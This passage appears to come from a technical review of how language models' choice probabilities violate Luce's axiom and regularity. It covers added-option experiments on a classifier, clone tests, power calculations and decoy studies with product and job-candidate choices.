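| Unrelated label | 0.20, 0.23, 0.17 | +0.046 (0.024 to 0.068) | −0.009 | 0.1% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20, 0.21, 0.24 | +0.034 (0.013 to 0.055) | +0.053 | 0.1% |
| Label similar to A | 0.31, 0.26, 0.24 | +0.008 (−0.019 to 0.035) | +0.104 | 1.0% |
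| Label similar to B | 0.32, 0.24, 0.25 | +0.099 (0.073 to 0.124) | +0.179 | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.52, 0.43, 0.56 | +0.360 (0.330 to 0.389) | +0.572 | 10.4% |

For the bank messages and requests, the typical shifts were 0.20 to 0.52 nats, while run-to-run noise was 0.15 to 0.17. All ten results remained significant after Holm's correction. A shift of 0.3 nats would change a probability of 0.70 to 0.63 or 0.76. The row for labels similar to A again shows why the signed mean is a poor test of Luce's axiom. The mean's interval lies within 0.04 nats of zero, even though the typical shift is about 0.3.

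Rounding could cause false shifts when a probability is near 0.05. When Rajput and colleagues kept only messages where B had at least 0.10, the typical shifts were 0.21 to 0.30 nats for the first four kinds of option and 0.61 for the paraphrase. Rounding a probability of 0.10 typically adds only about 0.04 nats of error to a shift, so it is unlikely to explain these results.

Labels similar to A or B, and the paraphrase, moved the odds more when they came first in the list. An unrelated label in first place had almost no average effect, so moving the original pair down the list doesn't seem to be the cause. The wording of the labels was not the cause either, because the shifts were at least as large on 200 messages where the researchers named the options "Option 37" and so on and put each label's text in a description field.

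In a second experiment, the list grew to as many as 255 options, with A and B still in the first two places. The added options were either unrelated labels or other labels from the same set.

| Options on the list | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift, unrelated labels (nats) | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Typical shift, same-set labels (nats) | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
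| Signed shift, unrelated labels (nats) | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.24 | −0.32 | −0.31 |

A shift of 1 nat in the log odds could take a probability of 0.70 down to 0.46 or up to 0.86. Long lists of unrelated labels also pushed the odds towards the wrong label, and accuracy over all messages fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. The two kinds of filler are harder to compare at the right of the table, because the bank set has only 77 labels and so most of its "same-set" list of 255 was also unrelated labels.

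### The clone test

The paraphrase can distinguish between two theories of how a duplicate affects choice. Under Luce's axiom, adding an exact copy of B doesn't change the odds of A against B, but it halves the odds of A against B and its copy combined. Under the rival theory, elimination by aspects, which Amos Tversky published in 1972, the chooser picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, discards every option without it, and repeats until one option remains. Because the copy has the same features as B, no feature can eliminate one and keep the other, and A's probability stays the same. B and its copy split B's original probability, which doubles the odds of A against B, as in Debreu's example. This is a shift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in the log odds.

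| | Shift in A against B (nats) | Shift in A against B and the added option together (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's axiom, exact copy | 0 | −0.69 |
| Elimination by aspects, exact copy | +0.69 | 0 |
| Jev | +0.365 (0.335 to 0.396) | −0.110 (−0.163 to −0.060) |
| Kev-4B | +0.005 | −0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base, options in the prompt | −0.01 | −0.43 |

The test excluded a few paraphrases that resembled A more than B, so Jev's 0.365 differs slightly from the 0.360 above. Jev fits neither theory exactly. A's average probability barely fell, from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas under Luce's axiom an exact copy of B would have lowered it to about 0.49. But the paraphrase received only 0.124 of the 0.360 it shared with B, about a third instead of half.

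Rajput and colleagues put Jev 53% of the way from Luce's prediction to Tversky's on the first measure and 84% on the second. The figures differ mainly because a paraphrase is not an exact copy. The gap between the two columns depends only on how B and the added option divide their joint probability. It is 0.69 nats for an even split and 0.475 for Jev. If the paraphrase had been a perfect substitute for B while taking its observed share, the odds of A against B would have shifted by about 0.475 nats. The actual shift was 0.365 nats, or 77% of that, so the paraphrase largely, though not fully, substituted for B.

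Duplication can therefore justify most of the violation caused by the paraphrase, but not the violation caused by the unrelated labels. The unrelated labels are thus better evidence that Jev's odds depend on the list in ways they shouldn't.

### Checking the instrument

Kev-4B provides a check that the test doesn't find violations where none exist. It scores each option separately, so its true shift is known to be zero. On the same contested texts, its measured shifts were 0.01 to 0.03 nats, so the choice of texts and the analysis can't have created Jev's shifts of 0.20 or more. Kev-4B also satisfies Luce's axiom in the clone test. Its combined shift of −0.56 falls short of the −0.69 expected from an equally strong paraphrase, but its gap between the columns is about 0.565, so the shortfall is what the axiom implies when a paraphrase is somewhat weaker than the original.

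The much larger shifts in Qwen3.5-4B-Base show that the method detects large effects when a model reads the whole list. This is a weaker check, since nobody knew beforehand how large the shifts should be. Qwen3.5-4B-Base also chose the correct label in only 55% of the contested pairs, compared with 73% for Jev and 75% for Kev-4B, so much of the shift in its odds may have had little to do with the messages.

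The separate yes-or-no questions described earlier provide a further check because they keep the service and the messages the same. The ratios between their "yes" probabilities hardly changed. However, these questions were less accurate than choosing from the list, by 8.7 percentage points on average and by more on long lists. With 128 options, the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 69% of the time, compared with 85% when Jev chose from the list. Ties occurred in only 4% of calls, so they don't explain the loss. The decision rules had allowed a loss of at most two points, so this remedy failed.

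A model can keep the odds between two options fixed and still answer poorly when the list is long. Kev-4B's accuracy on contested messages fell from 75% with two options to 58% with 255, most of them unrelated, because every extra option took some of the probability. Jev's accuracy fell from 73% to 63%.

### What the Jev results cover

The study tested only one product version, jev-1.13.0, with short option names. Its questions have right answers, so a shift in the odds is an error in a probability, not a change in the model's preferences. The shifts may differ in size when a model chooses by preference, as it does between flights. The shift estimates also cover only contested texts, where a change in the odds is most likely to change the answer.

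People did little of the checking. The language model Claude helped design the study and write the analysis code, and a separate Claude reviewer recomputed the main results. Claude also reviewed 300 of the similar labels for any that happened to be correct answers, and a language model drafted the paraphrases. Mistakes in these materials could have enlarged the shifts from similar labels and paraphrases, but they matter less for the shifts from unrelated labels.

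The messages, code, responses and preregistration are available only on request, so readers can't check the decision rules or recompute the figures from the paper alone. Repeating the work would be cheap, since the main run cost $6.79.

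## Testing whether an added option raises another's probability

Regularity is violated only if adding an option makes an existing option more probable. In the example of two flights chosen 500 times each, adding flight C changed the counts to 480 for A, 330 for B and 190 for C. The odds of A over B changed enough to violate Luce's axiom, but A and B were both chosen less often, so these data are no evidence against regularity.

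### Comparing one option's share in two menus

Before collecting data, the experimenter names the option that should gain, usually a decoy's target. Let p₂ be its share of the valid answers to the pair, p₃ its share of all valid answers to the menu of three, and p̄ the average of the two. With n answers per menu, the test statistic is

z = (p₃ − p₂) / √[2p̄(1 − p̄)/n].

The test is one-sided because regularity allows A's share to fall, so z must exceed 1.645 to show a violation at the 5% level. If a model picks A 55 times out of 100 from the pair and 63 times out of 100 when A's decoy is present, z is 0.08/0.070 = 1.15. A rise at least this large would occur about one time in eight even if A's probability had not changed. Detecting a true rise from 0.55 to 0.63 with 80% probability takes about 465 answers per menu. The result applies only to the temperature used. Pooling answers across wordings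 can't create a false violation if both menus use the same mix of wordings.

The test has little power because the decoy, C, takes some choices itself. If C has probability c, and A gets a share s of the choices between A and B, then A's probability in the larger menu is (1 − c)s. Regularity fails only if this exceeds A's probability in the pair, so A has to gain more from B than it loses to C. In the table, A's probability in the pair is 0.55, and adding C always raises the log-odds of A over B by 0.33 nats. The last two columns give the number of answers per menu needed for 80% power in one-sided tests at the 5% level.

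| C's share | A's probability with C | Change in A | Answers needed to reject regularity | Answers needed to reject Luce's axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.630 | +0.080 | 465 | 470 |
| 2% | 0.617 | +0.067 | 660 | 475 |
| 5% | 0.599 | +0.049 | 1,280 | 480 |
| 10% | 0.567 | +0.017 | 10,500 | 495 |
| 15% | 0.536 | −0.015 | no violation to find | 510 |

A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that regularity holds. In the example with 55 and 63 choices, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on A's true gain is 19 percentage points. Anyone claiming that a model satisfies regularity should report this limit and compare it with the largest gain that would not matter.

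An added option doesn't always have to be unpopular to raise another's probability. In one economic model of human giving, a new option makes people less responsive to money, which moves probability from likely choices to unlikely ones. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (Hashidate and Yoshihara, 2026) gives an example in which someone either keeps $10 or splits it evenly. Adding the option of giving everything away raises the probability of an even split from 0.285 to 0.322. The new option takes 0.195, and the probability of keeping everything falls from 0.715 to 0.483. These figures come from the model, but the paper also cites an experiment with the same menus in which 42% of 104 people violated regularity.

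A similar effect can occur in a language model when a longer list weakens a position effect. In the earlier example, adding a third flight reduced the advantage of being listed first from 2.0 to 0.5 nats, and the cheap flight's share, averaged over both orders, rose from 0.532 to 0.570. The model never picked the third flight, and its underlying preference between the other two did not change. For software that shuffles its lists, this violates regularity, but a placebo would cause it as easily as a decoy.

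### Two decoys and no pair

Some experiments offer {A, B, D} and {A, B, E}, where D is a decoy for A and E is a decoy for B, but never offer the pair alone. They can still reveal a failure of regularity. If the model had to choose from the pair, the probabilities of A and B would sum to 1. Under regularity, A can't be more probable with D present than in the pair, and B can't be more probable with E present. Therefore

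P(A in {A, B, D}) + P(B in {A, B, E}) ≤ 1.

If A gets 0.56 with its decoy and B gets 0.52 with its own, the sum is 1.08, and regularity fails for at least one of them. The sum doesn't show whether it fails for A, B or both. Both gained if the pair would have split evenly without a decoy, but only B gained if it would have split 0.60 to 0.40.

With n answers per menu, the standard error of the sum is √[(0.56 × 0.44 + 0.52 × 0.48)/n]. With 100 answers per menu this is 0.070, so the excess of 0.08 is only 1.14 standard errors, and 80% power takes about 480 answers per menu. The sum rule can be useful even when the experimenter also has answers for the pair. If the decoys raise A from 0.52 to 0.56 and B from 0.48 to 0.52, detecting either gain separately would take about 1,900 answers per menu. The sum rule requires fewer because it adds the two gains and doesn't use the baseline.

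Choice probabilities can differ between the two decoys without violating regularity. Suppose each decoy is chosen with probability 0.12, and A and B get 0.50 and 0.38 when A's decoy is present, but 0.42 and 0.46 when B's is. The odds of A against B fall from 1.32 to 0.91, which violates Luce's axiom. But A's 0.50 with its own decoy and B's 0.46 with its own sum to 0.96, which is less than 1, so regularity would hold if A's probability without a decoy were anywhere from 0.50 to 0.54. A study with these results would have found a decoy effect without showing that adding a decoy raised either option's probability.

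### Four or more options

With three options in total, choice probabilities that satisfy regularity in every menu fit some random utility model. The only other requirement random utility makes is

1 − P(A in {A, B}) − P(A in {A, C}) + P(A in {A, B, C}) ≥ 0,

and likewise for B and C. The left side is the probability that A ranks last. Regularity already guarantees that it isn't negative, because B does at least as well against A alone as it does in the full menu, and so does C.

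With four options, regularity is no longer enough. The further conditions are the Block–Marschak inequalities, named after H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak, who published them in 1960. One of them is

P(A in {A, B}) − P(A in {A, B, C}) − P(A in {A, B, D}) + P(A in {A, B, C, D}) ≥ 0.

Under random utility, the left side is the probability that A beats B but loses to both C and D. It counts the draws in which A beats B, then subtracts those in which A also beats C and those in which A also beats D. Draws in which A beats all three are subtracted twice, so the last term adds them back once. In the earlier example of four flights that satisfied regularity but not random utility, the left side is 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.25 = −0.05. Detecting this negative value with 80% power would take about 2,270 sampled answers for each of the four menus.

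There are 32 such inequalities for four options and about 2.4 million for 18. Testing them one by one would be impractical, so researchers use order-constrained tests, which check whether the probabilities could satisfy all the inequalities together. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) describes a Bayesian version for language models' choices between pairs. The paper concerns transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but the method also works for regularity and the Block–Marschak inequalities.

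For a single added option, the experimenter starts by treating every possible set of probabilities for the two menus as equally plausible. One third of these sets satisfy regularity for both A and B. The experimenter then uses the data to update the probability that regularity holds. Dividing the updated probability by one third gives the Bayes factor in favour of regularity over a model with no constraints, and this factor can't exceed 3 however much data there is.

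The starting assumption gives C a third of the choices on average, which can make the Bayes factor misleading when C is a decoy that the model rarely chooses. Suppose the pair gives 55 choices of A and 45 of B, and the larger menu gives 63 of A, 36 of B and 1 of C. The probability that regularity holds falls to about 6%, and the Bayes factor is about 0.17, which looks like moderate evidence against regularity. Yet counts of 54, 45 and 1 in the larger menu, which satisfy regularity exactly, also give a factor of only about 0.33. When C gets 1% of the choices, regularity requires A's probability to stay within about a point of its old value, and 100 answers are too few to show that it did. A better starting assumption for a decoy is that the model will rarely choose it.

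A second kind of order-constrained test measures the distance between the observed probabilities and the closest random utility probabilities, then uses simulated data to estimate how large that distance would be by chance. Both kinds of test need choices from menus of different sizes.

### Decoys among products

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) was the first large decoy test on language models. It asked models to choose between two frying pans, phones, cars or properties described by price and quality, then added a decoy meant to favor the cheaper or the more expensive option and compared the results with choices from the original pair. The researchers wrote four prompt templates per product, filled in different prices and ratings, and listed the options in every order, which gave 432 prompts with two options and 5,184 with three.

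Itzhak and colleagues' score is the target's share of answers with the decoy minus its share without it. The instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions) gave one answer per prompt, choosing the most likely token at every step, as at a temperature of zero. For the untuned models, the researchers took the answer with the highest adjusted likelihood. The scores therefore measure how often models chose the target across prompts, not its probability on any one prompt. A positive score still violates regularity on average if the two-option and three-option prompts give the same weight to each pair of products. All four product categories had 12 three-option prompts for every two-option prompt, which is consistent with equal weights.

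The last column of the table adds the two scores, which Itzhak and colleagues do not do. If both scores use the same pairs, this total is the amount by which the sum rule's left side exceeds 1, because the shares of the two options in the pair sum to 1.

| Model | Decoy for the expensive option | Decoy for the cheaper option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci (untuned) | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.32 |
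| DaVinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| T5 (untuned) | +0.02 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | −0.18 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Mistral 7B (untuned) | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +0.24 | −0.03 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4 | +0.38 | +0.05 | +0.43 |

GPT-4 shows the clearest failure. Its prompts included one unrelated example question because it sometimes declined to choose without one. The 38-point gain for the expensive option was statistically significant, but the 5-point gain for the cheaper one was not. If adding any third option made GPT-4 more likely to choose the expensive product, that would raise the first gain and lower the second by about the same amount. Half the sum of the two gains, about 21 points, would then be a fairer estimate of the decoy's own effect.

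The other models could get negative scores without resisting decoys. DaVinci almost always chose the last option in the list. A model that always did this would pick the target in half of the pairs and a third of the larger menus, for a score of −0.17, which is very close to DaVinci's actual scores. Flan-T5 XXL chose the expensive option in nearly 100% of pairs, so a decoy could hardly raise that option's share. When the expensive decoy was added, the model sometimes picked it, although it was the worse product.

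Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning introduces or amplifies human-like biases, but the evidence for decoys is mixed. The tuned version of T5 scored higher than the original for the cheaper option but lower for the expensive one. In the GPT-3 family, part of the rise may have occurred only because the later models no longer always chose the last option. The significance tests treat the prompts as independent, although the prompts come from four templates per product, so the tests understate the uncertainty about results with other wordings.

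### Decoys among job candidates

Valkanova and Yordanov also measured the target's share of all answers with and without a decoy, and they note that a higher share with the decoy violates regularity. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo to act as a recruiter in six occupations. For the nursing job, the target had 3 years' experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, the competitor had 6 and 3, and the decoy had 2 and 5. The prompt described the two qualifications as equally important.

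For GPT-3.5, the researchers read the label probabilities and averaged them over all six orders of the candidates. GPT-4 Turbo didn't return token probabilities, so they collected 100 answers per order at a temperature of 1. The decoy raised the target's probability in all six occupations with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4 Turbo, the increase was significant in every occupation except mechanical engineering. With 600 GPT-4 Turbo answers per menu and nearly even odds, a difference has to be at least about 7 percentage points to be significant at the 1% level they used.

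The order of the candidates mattered a great deal. In one order of the nursing candidates, GPT-4 Turbo's probability of choosing the target rose from almost zero without the decoy to almost one with it. A change in position effects could therefore have caused some of the gains. The best evidence against this explanation comes from a second experiment, where Valkanova and Yordanov gave the added candidate every possible combination of qualifications. Candidates who were worse only than the target generally raised the target's probability, and those who were worse only than the competitor raised the competitor's. Candidates who were worse than both, and so served as placebos, had little effect. A longer list would not by itself produce this pattern.

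In the second experiment, changing the mechanical engineering decoy's degree from a master's to a PhD, which matched the target's, also significantly raised GPT-4 Turbo's probability of choosing the target. Because this result came from a search over many positions, it needs to be tested again. GPT-4 Turbo also showed signs of a compromise effect. It was more likely to choose the target when a candidate with 1 and 8 years' experience was added, which put the target in the middle. Regularity can therefore fail without a dominated option.

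Some of the added candidates were better than the target but could not be hired because they had no work permit. Adding them often raised the target's probability too, though less consistently. The eligible candidates were the same in both prompts, so this is evidence that mentioning an ineligible candidate can change the choice.

In a third experiment, Valkanova and Yordanov varied the decoy's gender by changing the pronouns. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target reliably only when both had the same gender, and in two occupations a male decoy lowered a female target's chances. GPT-4 Turbo showed no significant difference on average, but its results varied between occupations. Pronouns don't affect the qualifications, so these results suggest the effect depends partly on how alike the target and decoy seem.

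Warning the models about the decoy effect did not reliably reduce it. Valkanova and Yordanov added a passage that explained the effect, stated the regularity condition, gave an example and recommended comparing candidates in pairs. The average effect did not change significantly in either model, but the test compared only six occupations, so it could detect only a very consistent change. For GPT-4 Turbo, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists, and slightly increased it for some other jobs. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role also made no significant difference.

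### The survey example

In the survey example from *Measuring the Machine*, "very important" gets 84% with the longer list of answers and 75% with the shorter one, which would also violate regularity. But the thesis gives these as probabilities a model "might" assign, so the comparison is an illustration, not a reported measurement. The thesis reports the 84% elsewhere as the result for PaLM-62B, a Google model, on the same question about family, but it reports no such result for the 75%.

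The thesis reports that models repeatedly changed the relative probabilities of the remaining answers when one was removed. The prompt must therefore have included the list of answers. If the model had scored each answer separately after an unchanged question, removing one and rescaling the rest would have kept their ratios fixed and raised "very important" above 84%. Nobody can repeat the 2022 tests exactly, because Google has since retired the models.

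### More recent models

There is less direct evidence on regularity for later models. The digital-twin experiment by Peng and colleagues tested it by comparing the target's share of all choices with and without a decoy. People violated regularity, but the GPT-4.1 twins chose the target so often without a decoy that adding one could hardly raise its share.

Rajput and colleagues tested only Luce's axiom on Jev and list a regularity test as future work. But their results imply that regularity failed on some individual messages, because adding an unrelated news topic moved the odds while the topic itself took almost no probability. The small average shift towards the correct label appeared only where Jev already gave that label the higher probability. This suggests that the extra option made Jev's probabilities slightly more extreme, which would raise the probability of the leading label without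 making it look better by comparison. The paraphrase of the wrong label caused the largest violation of Luce's axiom, but it took enough probability that the correct label's average fell slightly, so it did not violate regularity on average.

Buchanan and Foster likewise report only how the odds between two investments changed when they added a worse one. Regularity probably also fails for the models with the largest shifts. If the two original investments start at even odds, a shift of 2.7 nats, the figure implied by Gemma 4 31B's score, raises one of them above 50% unless the model chooses the worse investment nearly half the time. That seems unlikely, because Gemma always preferred the better investment when one option was better on both return and risk.

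Two other 2026 studies test random utility. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that language models' choices between pairs are inconsistent with random utility in nearly all cases, but the paper uses a narrower definition. It assumes that each option has a fixed score and that every score gets independent noise from the same distribution. Under this assumption, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Random utility in general doesn't require this. A chooser who follows the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often picks A over B two thirds of the time and B over C two thirds of the time, but A over C only one third of the time. This chooser fits random utility and satisfies regularity. The results are therefore evidence against fixed scores with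 simple noise, but they don't show whether an added option raises another's probability.

The other study, *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026), varies the menu itself. It offered GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash 8,807 menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches, about 3% of all possible menus with at least two watches. It then measured the distance between each language model's choices and the nearest random utility model, which was smaller for DeepSeek V4 Flash than for GPT-6 Luna. A failure of regularity would increase this distance, but so would choices that satisfy regularity and violate another Block–Marschak inequality.
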